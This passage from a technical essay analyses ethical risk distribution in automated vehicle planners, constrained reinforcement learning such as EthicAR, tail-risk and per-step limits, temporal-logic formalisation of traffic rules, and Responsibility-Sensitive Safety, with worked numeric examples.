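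In the simulation, the other road users follow fixed paths and never brake for the car. Avoiding a collision is therefore always up to the car, so both comparisons leave out the responsibility principle. The equal weights in the first comparison were only an example. Many scenes are deliberately critical. There were also so few collisions that a difference as small as 1.50 versus 1.58 may be chance.

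### When equality makes people less safe

Suppose a car must choose between two trajectories with the same worst harm, and the planner gives average risk and equality a weight of 1 each. The risks in this invented example are unrealistically high, but dividing them all by a thousand would not change which trajectory the planner chooses.

| Trajectory | Risks to three people | Average risk | Average difference | Cost |
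|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01, 0.02, 0.06 | 0.030 | 0.033 | 0.063 |
| B | 0.06, 0.06, 0.06 | 0.060 | 0 | 0.060 |

The planner chooses B, which makes two people less safe than A does and nobody safer. If the third person is the cyclist, B might mean passing just as closely while driving nearer to the oncoming traffic. Philosophers call this levelling down, and it is a standard objection to valuing equality for its own sake. Geisslinger gives a more extreme case, in which the equality principle ranks certain maximum harm to two people above a 10 percent chance of slight harm to one of them. The other principles would easily outweigh equality in that case, but they don't in the choice between A and B.

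The weights determine whether levelling down can happen. Suppose a trajectory raises the safest person's risk by a small amount ε and changes nothing else. The average risk rises by ε/n. The difference between that person's risk and each of the n − 1 others' shrinks by ε, and there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the average difference falls by 2ε/n. The cost therefore falls whenever w_E is more than half of w_B, however many people are involved. The equal weights in Geisslinger and colleagues' main comparison are well above this threshold. The survey weights, with w_E at 0.12 and w_B at 0.53, are below it, and with them the planner would choose A.

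In the simulation, the equality-only planner caused less harm to vulnerable road users than any other planner, although total harm was more than a third higher than with average risk alone. A priority rule could keep some of this protection without levelling down. It gives extra weight to people at high risk but doesn't count a smaller difference between people's risks as a gain in itself. One simple version adds up the squares of the risks. The sum is 0.0041 for trajectory A and 0.0108 for B, so the planner chooses A. Sharing A's total risk equally, at 0.03 each, would lower the sum to 0.0027, so the rule still favours an even split when the total risk stays the same.

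A strict ranking also selects A. It compares the highest risks first, which tie at 0.06, and then the next highest, where A has 0.02 instead of 0.06. But it would also select exposing all three people to a risk of 0.060 over exposing one to 0.061 and the other two to 0.001. The squared version avoids this, though someone has to decide how steeply the penalty should rise with risk.

### The dispute over the principles

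According to *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026), Lando Kirchmair and Norbert Paulo objected in 2023 that the planner takes some ethical principles out of context and that the principles can directly oppose each other in certain scenarios.

The worst-harm term seems the clearest example of a principle used outside the context it was meant for. John Rawls proposed maximin for choosing the basic institutions of a society, where the worst-off are the people with the poorest prospects in life. The planner applies it to the largest harm in any possible collision over two seconds, however unlikely the collision. A pedestrian on the pavement with a one-in-a-billion chance of being hit could determine the whole term, while a cyclist who is far more likely to be hit has no influence on it. This may help explain why the term protected vulnerable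 road users so badly in the simulation.

Geisslinger's examples show that the principles conflict. Under the average-risk principle, a 50 percent chance of maximum harm to one person is better than a 50 percent chance of harm of 0.6 to each of two people. Under the worst-harm principle, certain harms of 0.6 and 0.5 are better than a 50 percent chance of maximum harm to each person. Geisslinger argues for combining the principles because using any one alone sometimes leads to a choice that most people would reject.

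Geisslinger also explains why the dissertation leaves out other principles. Egoism and altruism both require knowing which person you are, which Rawls's idea of fairness rules out. Choosing at random could mean rejecting the trajectory that looks best. The planner can't ask everyone for consent ten times a second. Geisslinger calls the resulting list a first suggestion and doesn't claim it is complete.

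This is a reasonable defence against the second objection, but it means the weights determine the outcome of every conflict. The planner switches between A and B when w_E passes 0.9 of w_B, and no ethical theory specifies that number. *A Framework for Human-Reason-Aligned Trajectory Evaluation in Automated Vehicles* (2025) reports a related criticism, that ethical planners don't make clear how designers select principles and resolve conflicts between them. According to Hölzer's (2025) review in *Enter Technico*, Paulo and Kirchmair argue in a later book that the public has to decide whom cars should save. The defence is weaker against the first objection, because giving a smaller weight to a principle that doesn't fit the situation only reduces the damage.

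### Risk from another person's perspective

Tolksdorf and colleagues criticize the planner for not accounting for other people's uncertainty about what the car will do. The planner calculates everyone's risk from the car's information, which includes its own plan. A driver who has the car in a blind spot doesn't know that plan and may be alarmed when the car cuts in. They also say that the planner ignores differences in how badly a collision would hurt each party, but that seems mistaken, since its harm formula gives very different values for the cyclist and the car's occupants.

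Their own planner calculates two risks for every pair of car and road user. One reflects the car's uncertainty about the other person's movement, and the other reflects that person's uncertainty about the car's. Adding these up over the planning horizon, with a discount for later moments, gives an egoistic cost J_e and an altruistic cost J_a. The collective cost is the average of the two:

J_c = (J_e + J_a) / 2

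Tolksdorf and colleagues ran all three versions, each combined with a goal of efficient travel, in 683 CommonRoad scenarios. Of these, 547 were at T-junctions, and the rest involved merging lanes or an American highway. For the altruistic and collective versions, they tried low, moderate and high levels of uncertainty about the car.

Compared with the egoistic version, the collective version raised the car's own risk cost by 7.5 to 8.7 percent and lowered the cost for each other road user by 8.4 to 22.3 percent. The altruistic version had the highest total risk cost because it put a lot of risk on the car without consistently making other people much safer than the collective version did. Uncertainty also changed the driving. In one merging scenario, the collective version sped up into a narrow gap when other drivers could predict its movement well, and slowed down to take a larger gap when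 they couldn't.

These percentages describe a weighted cost, so they can't be read as reductions in injuries. Tolksdorf and colleagues set the levels of uncertainty by hand, because models of what other road users expect from a car are still at an early stage. As in Geisslinger and colleagues' simulations, the other vehicles didn't react.

This cost also mixes danger with fright, so it is unclear what kind of wrong it measures. A cyclist who hasn't noticed the car behind is very uncertain about it, so the collective version would probably leave more room. But that uncertainty makes a collision more likely only if it changes what the cyclist does, for example by causing a startled swerve. Danger and fright are both worth reducing, but a limit on the combined cost wouldn't show the cyclist how likely an injury is. A cyclist who looked over their shoulder might also get a closer pass than one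 who didn't, if the pattern in the merging scenarios held for bicycles. Across those scenarios, the collective version kept an average of 9.12 metres from the nearest vehicle when others were fairly certain about its movements and 9.52 metres when they were very uncertain.

### What the harm scale treats as equal

Because H is the probability of at least a serious injury, a broken thigh bone and a death count the same. Geisslinger and colleagues deliberately avoid judging whether death or a lifelong disability is worse, but counting them as equal is itself a judgment. It also affects driving. At speeds where a pedestrian would almost certainly be seriously injured, H is already close to 1, so slowing down enough to make the crash survivable barely lowers it. Lesser injuries hardly count, so a bump that would certainly break a cyclist's wrist but almost never do anything worse has an H close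 to 0.

The scale also leaves out most facts about the people involved. It excludes age and gender, as the German and EU expert groups recommend, so a frail cyclist of 80 gets the same value as a fit one of 25. It also excludes helmet use, which avoids Goodall's problem of cars aiming at the better-protected motorcyclist. The number of people in a vehicle can't be included because the autonomous car's sensors don't detect it, so a car with five people inside counts the same as a car with one.

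An engineer could add a separate term for the probability of death, but someone would then have to decide how many serious injuries are as bad as one death.

### Discounting the risk of people who break rules

The responsibility term reduces the weight the planner gives to some people's risk, on three grounds. First, the planner calculates which areas each road user could reach while obeying traffic rules, and assigns that person responsibility for a possible collision outside those areas. Second, motorists always get a small value of r because heavy, fast vehicles bring more danger to the road. Third, a driver who could run into the vehicle ahead is responsible for keeping clear of it. Geisslinger and colleagues do not set exact values.

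They argue that the discount is fair and that it discourages people from stepping in front of automated cars on the assumption that the cars will stop. The second reason seems weak, because the discount can only deter pedestrians who know about it, and the prospect of being hit is already a strong deterrent.

Kauppinen, in *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?*, makes a stronger case for fairness. In the paper's example, three students racing home from a party jump over a wall in front of a truck. The driver can't stop in time, and can avoid them only by steering onto the footpath, where a man called Sven is walking back to work. Kauppinen thinks it would be wrong to steer towards Sven, even though that would endanger one person instead of three. The students don't deserve to be hit, but they took a gamble and Sven didn't, so it is fairer for them to bear the risk they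 created.

The planner's formula can produce this verdict only with a large discount. Say each person in the truck's path has a risk of 0.3 and the potential harms are the same. The equality and worst-harm terms then come out equal for both options, so the choice depends on average risk and responsibility. Driving on costs less than swerving if

(1 − r) × 0.9 < 0.3

This requires r to be above two-thirds for each student.

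In Kauppinen's second case, three marathon runners follow misleading signs off the closed route and jump over a barrier in front of a car. They have good reason to think there is no traffic, so they aren't gambling. A planner that checks only whether people are where the rules allow would give the runners and the students the same r. Kauppinen concludes that people are better than machines at judging responsibility quickly, and that this is one reason to restrict automated driving where cars interact a lot with people, though it must be weighed against the accidents that automated driving would prevent. Geisslinger and colleagues accept that a careless pedestrian differs from one running for their life, but say that the planner has to work with the information it can get. That information can also be misleading, and Geisslinger describes a vehicle that appears to be at fault but is reacting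 properly to another vehicle outside the car's sensor range.

With a large discount, the equality term can also make the car try to increase the risk to a responsible person, which Geisslinger wants to rule out. Suppose the planner uses the survey weights and there are two people, one of whom broke a rule and has r = 0.7. If the rule-breaker's risk is 0.01 and the other person's is 0.03, the terms for average risk, equality and responsibility add up to 0.0111. If the rule-breaker's risk rises to 0.03 as well, they add up to 0.0103. The planner would choose the second option because its total is lower, although it helps nobody. Replacing the equality term with a priority rule would prevent this.

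Kauppinen's argument also doesn't support using the discount in ordinary driving, because it concerns accidents that have become unavoidable, where the only question is who bears the risk. The planner adds the discounted risk to its penalties for discomfort and delay, so the safety of a cyclist who has just ridden through a red light counts for less against the passenger's convenience. Kauppinen holds that, by default, designers should put the higher chance of harm on a car's user rather than on an innocent outsider. The discount would also conflict with the duty of care that Gerdes defends.

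A fairer design would apply the discount only when no valid trajectory is left. The planner ignores comfort and travel time in that situation, so the discount could affect only how it divides risk between people. In ordinary traffic, the cyclist who ran the red light would get as much room as anyone else.

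## Training a driving policy under an ethical cost limit

Geisslinger's planner calculates everyone's risk while the car is driving. Developers can also apply the same formulas earlier, during training, so that a neural network learns to keep the risk low. They give the policy a reward for ordinary driving and a separate cost for endangering people, and they limit the cost. This is safe reinforcement learning, and it usually takes the form of a constrained Markov decision process, as in the policy test for admissibility:

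maximise J(π) subject to D(π) ≤ η

J(π) is the expected total reward of policy π, D(π) is its expected total cost, and η is the limit.

### How training finds the price of risk

Reinforcement learning needs a single number to increase. The usual solution is to subtract the cost from the reward at a price λ, called a Lagrange multiplier, and to let training adjust the price:

max over π, min over λ ≥ 0, of J(π) − λ(D(π) − η)

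The algorithm alternates between two steps. It improves the policy a little at the current price, and then it updates the price:

λ ← max(0, λ + k(D(π) − η))

Here k is the step size. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes λ as a learned price that rises while the cost is above the limit and can fall once the cost is safely below it.

Suppose a car meets one cyclist on each trip. Waiting earns 10 points and has no cost, while squeezing past earns 14 points and has a cost of 1. The cost limit is 0.25, and the step size k is 1. The penalty per unit of cost starts at 0, so the car always squeezes past. This puts its cost 0.75 over the limit, so the penalty rises by 0.75 per round. After six rounds, the penalty is 4.5 and squeezing past is worth only 9.5 points, so the car switches to waiting. Its cost is now 0.25 below the limit, and the penalty falls by 0.25 per round until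 squeezing past is again worth more than waiting.

The best policy within this limit squeezes past on a quarter of its trips and averages 11 points. To get near it with a fixed penalty, an engineer would have to know in advance that the critical penalty is 4, whereas training with a limit finds that value. But the limit works as an allowance, and a policy that maximises reward will tend to use all of it.

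*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) proved that, for a broad class of policies, the best value found using multipliers equals the best value under the limit. In the example, both are 11. This doesn't guarantee that the policy found will keep to the limit. At a multiplier of 4, always waiting, always squeezing past and every mixture of the two have the same value, but only some of them keep to the limit. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) therefore warns that the best multiplier may reveal little about the best policy. For neural networks, the 2019 result holds only approximately, and it doesn't ensure that training will find the solution. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) considers limits that must hold even if the model of the world is somewhat wrong.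 In that setting, developers can't count on the two values being equal.

The swings in the example occur in real training too, and a penalty weight that adjusts too slowly lets the policy break the limit in the meantime. Some newer methods adjust the weight with a feedback controller, which responds to how high the cost is, how long it has been too high and how fast it is changing. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) reports smaller swings with a controller of this type. Several limits at once are harder to meet. *LOCU* (2026) tried various controller settings on a task with multiple limits, and only a narrow range of them kept the costs fairly steady. Separate limits for cyclists, pedestrians and oncoming drivers would probably be harder to train with than a single limit on the total.

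The penalty weight is also used only during training. On the road, the car runs a fixed network that doesn't compare its cost with η, so the limit holds only to the extent that the simulator resembled real driving.

### EthicAR

In *Learning to Drive Ethically*, Li and Okhrin (2025) applied this method to Geisslinger and colleagues' risk formulas and called the resulting system EthicAR. They posted the paper in August 2025 and retitled it *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* that November.

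EthicAR has two levels. A neural network sets a target sideways position and speed for the car and the time it should take to reach them, up to two seconds. Conventional software then fits a smooth path to those targets and controls the steering and speed. The network's input describes the car, two points on the route ahead, the eight nearest vehicles and the four nearest pedestrians or cyclists, so it leaves out a fifth pedestrian at a crosswalk. The network also has a memory of recent moments, which helps it predict how others will move.

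Li and Okhrin trained the network with either of two costs. The ethical cost combines average risk, inequality of risk and worst harm, each weighted 3.33, so levelling down is possible here too. The selfish cost is ten times the average risk to the car itself.

Dangerous moments are rare in recorded traffic, so the cost is close to zero at most steps and the network has little to learn from. EthicAR therefore stores past moments and replays the informative ones more often. Each moment has the priority

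p = w_r·|δ_r| + w_c·|δ_c|

Here δ_r and δ_c are the errors in the network's predictions of future reward and future cost, and the weights w_r and w_c shift towards whichever error is larger. If the cost prediction was wrong by 5 and the reward prediction by 1, the weights are about 0.83 for cost and 0.17 for reward, and the priority is 4.3. If both predictions were wrong by 0.1, the priority is 0.1. A correction for this uneven sampling keeps the network from learning that near-crashes are common. *Safety-Polarized and Prioritized Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, 2025) also uses prioritised replay to handle sparse cost signals, and reports near-maximal safety on driving and control tasks.

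Li and Okhrin trained the agents on 1,300 scenarios from the Waymo Open Dataset, which was recorded on drives in six American cities, and tested them on 75 held-out scenarios. The table gives the average risks from the first version of the paper. The agents trained with a limit had it set to 0.6.

| Agent | Risk to others | Risk to the car itself |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, without a risk cost | 0.398 | 0.082 |
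| Ethical cost in the reward, no limit | 0.158 | 0.045 |
| EthicAR, ethical cost | 0.071 | 0.029 |
| EthicAR, selfish cost | 0.099 | 0.041 |
| EthicAR without prioritised replay, ethical cost | 0.165 | 0.049 |
| Version without the memory, ethical cost | 0.213 | 0.046 |

Adding the cost to the reward achieved nearly three-quarters of the reduction in risk to others. The full system more than halved the remaining risk, but not through the limit alone. Agents trained under the same limit without the replay or the memory did no better than the agent that had the cost in its reward, and they didn't consistently stay under the limit during training. The constraint made the policy obey the norm only once the network could learn from rare events.

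With the ethical cost, tightening the limit from 1 to 0.75 and then to 0.6 lowered the risk to others from 0.099 to 0.088 and then to 0.071. Li and Okhrin describe the same pattern for the selfish cost, but their figures rise from 0.119 to 0.157 before falling to 0.099.

They also found that the ethical version was safer for the car than the selfish version at limits of 0.6 and 0.75, and they suggest that cooperative driving benefits everyone. At a limit of 1, however, the selfish version was safer for the car, with a risk of 0.025 compared with 0.031. The result at the lower limits could also arise because the selfish agent has no incentive to reduce its own risk further once it meets the limit. Because the two costs are on different scales, 0.6 may also be a tighter limit for the ethical agent. The results support the weaker claim that protecting others need not endanger passengers, since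 both versions were much safer for the car than the standard agent.

### Following the cyclist

In one test scenario, the car comes up behind a cyclist on a two-lane road with dense traffic in the oncoming lane. The standard agent moved sideways until it was no longer on course to hit the cyclist, which made the time to collision infinite. It then tried to overtake with a very small gap. The versions without the replay or the memory behaved similarly. EthicAR stayed behind the cyclist, and the highest risk it posed to others was 0.1.

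With the oncoming lane full, staying behind the cyclist is surely right. But EthicAR never passed, so the scenario doesn't show how much room it would leave the cyclist or how long a gap in oncoming traffic it would need. Neither the reward nor the cost has a term for lane markings, so a solid centre line would not have changed its behaviour.

In another scenario, a car turned right into the road just ahead, although EthicAR had priority. EthicAR moved slightly left to make space for a cyclist beside it, then let the other car in. The standard agent and the version without prioritised replay both hit that car.

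### How much the risk figures can show

The agents' scores come from the same formula used to train them. A lower score therefore shows that training worked, but not that the formula measures danger correctly, and there are reasons to doubt that it does.

EthicAR's collision probability has two parts. The program first checks whether the outlines of the car and the other road user overlap on their predicted paths. If they don't, the probability is zero. A pass 30 centimetres from a cyclist who is riding straight could therefore count as having no chance of a collision at all, which leaves at most the worst-harm term to discourage it. If the outlines do overlap, the probability is

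P = e^(−D²/2)

where D is the distance between the car and the other person's predicted position, divided by the uncertainty about that position. As the uncertainty grows, D approaches 0 and P approaches 1. A real chance of contact would eventually shrink, because the person could be anywhere in a larger area. The figure of 0.071 is therefore an index of danger, and nobody should read it as a 7.1 percent chance of serious injury.

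The predictions are also unrealistically accurate. For pedestrians and cyclists, the formula uses the path each person took in the recording, plus random noise. The network doesn't receive these paths as input, but the cost it learns from depends on them. If a cyclist didn't swerve in the recording, the formula gives a swerve a very low probability, even though the possibility of a swerve is the main reason to leave room. Li and Okhrin also assume accurate perception, and they list predictions for pedestrians and cyclists as future work.

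The abstract of the November version adds a conflict measure. Across two benchmarks and five random seeds, the policy reduced the frequency of conflicts by 25 to 45 percent at matched task success, and comfort stayed within 5 percent. This reduction is better evidence of safer driving than a lower score on the training formula, because conflict frequency is a more independent measure.

Li and Okhrin don't derive their cost limit, η = 0.6, from any ethical principle. They tried three values, and the lowest gave the lowest risk to others. The limit applies to a discounted sum of three weighted terms, so it has no natural unit, and a regulator who wanted at most one serious injury per ten million trips couldn't work out what η should be.

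### Why an average limit is not a duty to each person

A policy with a cost of 0.1 on each of 99 trips and 50 on the hundredth has an average cost of 0.599, so it satisfies an average-cost limit of 0.6. If the cost of 50 came from nearly killing a cyclist, that cyclist still has a complaint despite the low cost of the other 99 trips, because the duty to avoid endangering people is owed to each person individually.

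The risk allowed under the limit may also fall more heavily on some people than others. With a single multiplier λ, the policy benefits from taking a risk whenever the reward gained exceeds λ times the ethical cost. Passing a slow cyclist saves more time than passing a fast one, so a well-trained policy would tend to take its allowed risks around the slowest riders, who are probably more often children or old people. This follows from the formula, but no experiment with EthicAR has tested it.

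EthicAR's ethical cost also averages over the people in each scene. Suppose a cyclist has a risk of 0.3 and nobody else is at risk. The average-risk and equality terms add up to about 1.5 if only the cyclist and the car are in the scene, but 0.25 if there are ten more road users. This matters little when a planner compares trajectories by risk within one scene, because the number of people stays the same. But under a fixed limit across many scenes, the same risk to a cyclist counts one-sixth as much on the busier street, apart from the worst-harm term.

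Discounting adds another distortion by giving later danger less weight. With a discount factor of 0.99 and ten steps per second, danger ten seconds into a trip gets 37 percent of the weight it would get at the start.

### Chance limits, tail limits and per-step limits

Stricter kinds of limit treat the hundred trips differently. In this table, the threshold of 1 is arbitrary.

| Limit | Value for the hundred trips | Result |
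|---|---|---|
| Average cost at most 0.6 | 0.599 | Pass |
| At most 1% of trips cost more than 1 | 1% | Pass |
| Worst 5% of trips average at most 1 | 10.08 | Fail |
| Every trip costs at most 1 | 50 | Fail |

A chance constraint limits how often the cost C may exceed a threshold c:

P(C > c) ≤ δ

This limit is easy to explain to the public, but it ignores severity. The hundred trips would still pass if the worst one cost 5,000. It can also encourage crashes. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (Schmid, Miller and colleagues, 2026) notes that engineers commonly minimise the expected cost of all trips, safe and unsafe. If a crash ends a trip, it also ends the delay, so a car allowed to crash once in a thousand trips could achieve the lowest expected cost by crashing on the slow ones. Schmid and colleagues fix this by minimising the operating cost of the safe trips only. They tested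 the method on a simple simulated robot moving among obstacles, so its value for traffic is still unknown.

A tail-risk limit does respond to severity. It usually applies to conditional value at risk, or CVaR, which is the average cost of the worst share δ of trips:

CVaR_δ(C) ≤ c

If the worst 1 percent of trips average at most c, no more than 1 percent of trips can exceed c, so a policy that meets this CVaR limit also meets the corresponding chance constraint. *Bridging Predictive Uncertainty and Safe Action* (2026) uses CVaR as a cautious substitute for a chance constraint on shortfalls in the safe distance. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025) trains policies under CVaR limits with the same Lagrangian method that works for limits on averages.

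The main difficulty is the amount of data needed. An estimate of the worst 1 percent of 1,000 trips uses only ten trips. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) derives how the noise in such an estimate grows as the share shrinks. Roughly, a share ten times smaller needs ten times as many trips. For the worst one in a million, collecting ten relevant trips would take ten million trips in total. GigaFlow's whole training run, divided into 160 million trips of ten kilometres, would provide only sixteen such estimates. Some leading CVaR methods also need fresh trips after every change to the policy, according to *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026). Developers can realistically use this approach to limit the worst few percent of trips, but serious injuries are far rarer.

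A per-step limit applies at every moment, so good driving earlier can't offset a dangerous pass now. Leng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, train a second network to predict the future cost Q_c of each action in each state, and penalise only the excess over a limit d:

max(0, Q_c(s, a) − d)

A cost far below d in one state does not allow a cost above d in another. If the policy still proposes an action over the limit, the program adjusts the action until its predicted cost is within the limit or the program runs out of attempts. Leng and colleagues report that their method had fewer collisions and crossed faster than the baselines at simulated intersections without traffic lights.

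Other methods learn a separate penalty multiplier for every state. This requires another neural network, and *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that this makes the multipliers fluctuate more. The network can also generalise wrongly and penalise safe states near dangerous ones too heavily. For instance, a car trained with it might avoid a wide, safe pass because it resembles a close one.

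### Results at intersections

*A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared several of these approaches in simulation. The table shows the results for left turns across dense traffic without a signal. "Frozen" means the car ran out of time because it had stopped or barely moved. Violations are collisions and traffic offences.

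| Approach | Success | Violations | Frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 61.3% | 35.3% | 3.3% |
| Limit on average cost | 67.8% | 23.1% | 9.4% |
| Separate limit in each state | 56.1% | 22.3% | 21.6% |
| Tail-risk objective | 83.3% | 15.5% | 1.2% |
| Rigid per-step barrier | 8.5% | 3.4% | 88.1% |
| Tail-risk objective with adjustable barrier | 86.3% | 7.9% | 5.8% |

The limit on average cost reduced violations by about a third, but nearly one turn in four still ended in a violation. The tail-risk agent did better on every measure. It chose actions by the average of the worst quarter of predicted outcomes, a much larger share than the rare events that matter most ethically. It also used tail risk as an objective and had no limit to meet. Part of its advantage may come from combining five networks, although an ensemble version of the reward-only agent still had violations on 28.5 percent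 of turns.

The barrier controls how quickly the car may use up its safety margin h. In its simplest form, it requires

h(next step) ≥ (1 − a) · h(now)

With a set to 0.1, a car ten metres from the edge of the safe region may move at most one metre closer to it in the next step. When strictly enforced, this rule kept violations low by holding the car to a slow average of 3.2 metres per second. The car also collected little varied experience to learn from.

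Li and colleagues solved this by loosening the barrier when the five networks are confident and tightening it when they aren't. The barrier loosens whenever uncertainty is below its 95th percentile, which should be about 95% of the time, so the limit is less strict than its formula suggests for most of the drive. If all five networks are confidently wrong about what a cyclist will do, the car gets extra freedom when it should have less. The experiments included only motor vehicles, so they don't show how often this would happen.

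Other driving systems make similar compromises. *Risk-Budgeted Control Framework for Balanced Performance and Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) notes that requiring zero risk at every step may leave the car with no allowed action, so it adds a slack variable and penalises its use. *When to Probe and When to Act* (2026) does the same with a tail-risk limit, at a price proportional to the violation. *RiSE-Drive* (2026) has no limit, and ranks candidate trajectories by

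average score − λ_tail · (average score − tail score) − λ_var · spread

Suppose a close pass has an average score of 0.9 and a tail score of 0.3, while waiting has an average score of 0.8 and a tail score of 0.7. If their spreads are equal, the car makes the close pass when λ_tail is below 0.2 and waits when λ_tail is above 0.2. The formula includes the cyclist's worst case, but an engineer still has to decide how much weight to give it against a faster trip.

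## Traffic rules, their order of priority and justified exceptions

A training objective that measures only risk does not distinguish a solid centre line from a broken one. That distinction comes from traffic law, which is written for people. Before a car can learn the law, engineers have to translate it into formulas that a program can use to check a trajectory.

### A passing rule as a formula

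Many engineers use temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) gives its rules the form "always, if a condition holds, then a requirement holds". In that form, a rule for passing cyclists is

G (beside → d ≥ 1.5)

G, for "globally", means at every moment of the drive. "Beside" is true while the car is level with the cyclist, the arrow means "if … then", and d is the gap between them in metres.

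Signal temporal logic, the version for measured quantities such as distance and speed, also gives a number called robustness. Its sign shows whether a trajectory kept the rule and its size shows by how much, as *Tractable Reinforcement Learning for Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) defines it. At a single moment, the robustness of "d ≥ 1.5" is d − 1.5. "Always" takes the lowest value over time, and "eventually" takes the highest. For the whole pass, then,

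ρ = min over t of (d(t) − 1.5)

where t covers the moments when the car is beside the cyclist. Suppose the gap is 1.9, 1.4, 1.2 and 1.6 metres at four such moments. The margins are 0.4, −0.1, −0.3 and 0.1, so ρ is −0.3, and the car broke the rule by 30 centimetres.

Training can use ρ as a reward, or require the size of any breach to stay at zero. Either way, moving from 0.9 to 1.2 metres counts as an improvement, whereas a pass/fail test would mark both distances as failures. *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (2026) trains a simulated highway driver with formulas of this kind. They feed into a "reward machine", a diagram whose arrows each carry a reward or penalty. Changing those numbers changes which driving habit takes priority, so although the rules are explicit, the rewards still determine how the rules are traded off against each other.

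Robustness also depends only on the worst moment. A car that dips to 1.2 metres for an instant scores the same as one that rides alongside the cyclist at 1.2 metres for ten seconds. Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026), in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, found the same problem with lane keeping. Two overtaking trajectories went equally far over the line and got equal scores, although only one returned to its lane. They add a weighted term for how long a breach lasts. Increasing the weight shifts the preference from shallow breaches to short ones, so somebody has to choose between them. Averaging over rules instead can hide a serious breach. In an example from Halder and colleagues, one averaging method combines −100 on one rule with 0.1 on another and gives −50.

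A car that never passes anyone never breaks the passing rule. To rule out this behavior, an engineer could add a second formula requiring the car to eventually get ahead of the cyclist, for instance within 60 seconds, although the law rarely sets such a time limit.

### What the words leave to the translator

Queensland's road rules let drivers overtake a stationary vehicle on the left if they can do so safely. A formalisation in the *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (2023) turns "it is safe to overtake to the left of the vehicle" into a single true-or-false term. The logic then determines whether the driver may overtake, but only after something outside the logic has determined whether overtaking is safe. *From Specifications to Behavior* (2019) formalises the Vienna Convention's ban on overtaking on the right. The ban has an exception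 for congested traffic, so a program applying it needs a definition of congested traffic.

For the car behind the cyclist, the translator has to settle at least these terms:

- "Overtake": whether it starts when the car pulls out or when it draws level. In *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, letting position labels such as "behind" and "left" partly overlap turned a rule about overtaking into a rule about passing.
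- "Safe distance": whether to measure from the car's door or its mirror, to the handlebar or the rider's elbow, and whether the distance grows with speed.
- "Reasonable": whether the car must allow for a wobble of 30 centimetres, a one-metre swerve or a fall.
- "Without undue delay": when the clock starts, how long is too long, and whether a queue of six cars matters more than one passenger.
- "Cross the line": whether this means a wheel, any part of the bodywork or the car's centre.

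*ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit et al., 2026) tested the last of these choices. The benchmark formalises 19 driving rules and compares trajectories by which rules they break. By default, the car's whole outline has to stay on the correct side of the road. Checking only its centre changed 69 preferences between trajectories, and in 171 comparisons a different rule decided the result. Scoring clearance from other vehicles by the total shortfall instead of the worst one changed only six preferences. Some of these choices barely matter, but it seems hard to know which without testing them.

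The UK Highway Code rules that Dagda and colleagues use in training contain many such choices. The following-distance rule multiplies a base stopping distance by the largest of four factors, for traffic, visibility, road surface and vehicle. If ice doubles the distance and fog alone would increase it by half, fog on an icy road adds nothing. A car fails the give-way rule if it doesn't start to slow, whether or not it endangers anyone.

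Their results also show why averaging over rules is risky. Before training on the rules, the policy passed 92.9 percent of all checks but never gave way in the pedestrian scenarios. The best version after training gave way every time. On icy roads, compliance with the speed rule rose from 43.6 to 100 percent. It had started low because the policy had copied an expert that drove too fast on ice. Following distance hardly improved, perhaps because it depends on what the vehicle ahead does. Its score rose from 0.75 to about 0.80 on a scale from −1 (no compliance) to 1 (full compliance).

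Obeying some laws also requires more information than the present state of the road. Ashton (2020), in *What criminal and civil law tells us about Safe RL techniques*, sorts laws by the information a learner needs to obey them. Obeying a speed limit requires only the current speed, but a ban on careless driving concerns a sequence of actions. "Undue delay" also depends on what happened earlier. If a policy's input covers only the current moment, it doesn't show whether the car has been behind the cyclist for five seconds or five minutes, so developers have to add a clock or a memory. Other laws depend on whether the driver caused a result or intended it. Ashton knew of no temporal logic that could express intent.

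### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) try to formalise the duty of care behind a traffic code rather than translate the code itself. They worked at Mobileye, which develops driver-assistance and self-driving systems. They wanted a formal model partly because of how much driving testing would require. By their estimate, showing that a car causes no more than one death per billion hours would take about 30 billion miles of driving, and any change to the planning software would mean starting again.

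Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety or RSS, has five rules: do not hit someone from behind, do not cut in recklessly, do not take the right of way, be careful where visibility is limited, and avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another. The first rule becomes a minimum following distance:

d_min = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + ρ·a)² / (2·b_r) − v_f² / (2·b_f)

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is now the rear car's response time, not robustness. The formula covers the worst case, in which the front car brakes at b_f while the rear car accelerates at rate a throughout the response time and then brakes at b_r. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

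Take two cars at 15 m/s (54 km/h), with a response time of 0.5 seconds, acceleration of 2 m/s² and front-car braking of 8 m/s². If the rear car brakes at 4 m/s², then

d_min = 7.5 + 0.25 + 32 − 14.06 ≈ 25.7 metres

If it brakes at 6 m/s², the third term falls to 21.33 and the distance to about 15.0 metres. Changing only the assumption about braking shortens the distance by more than ten metres.

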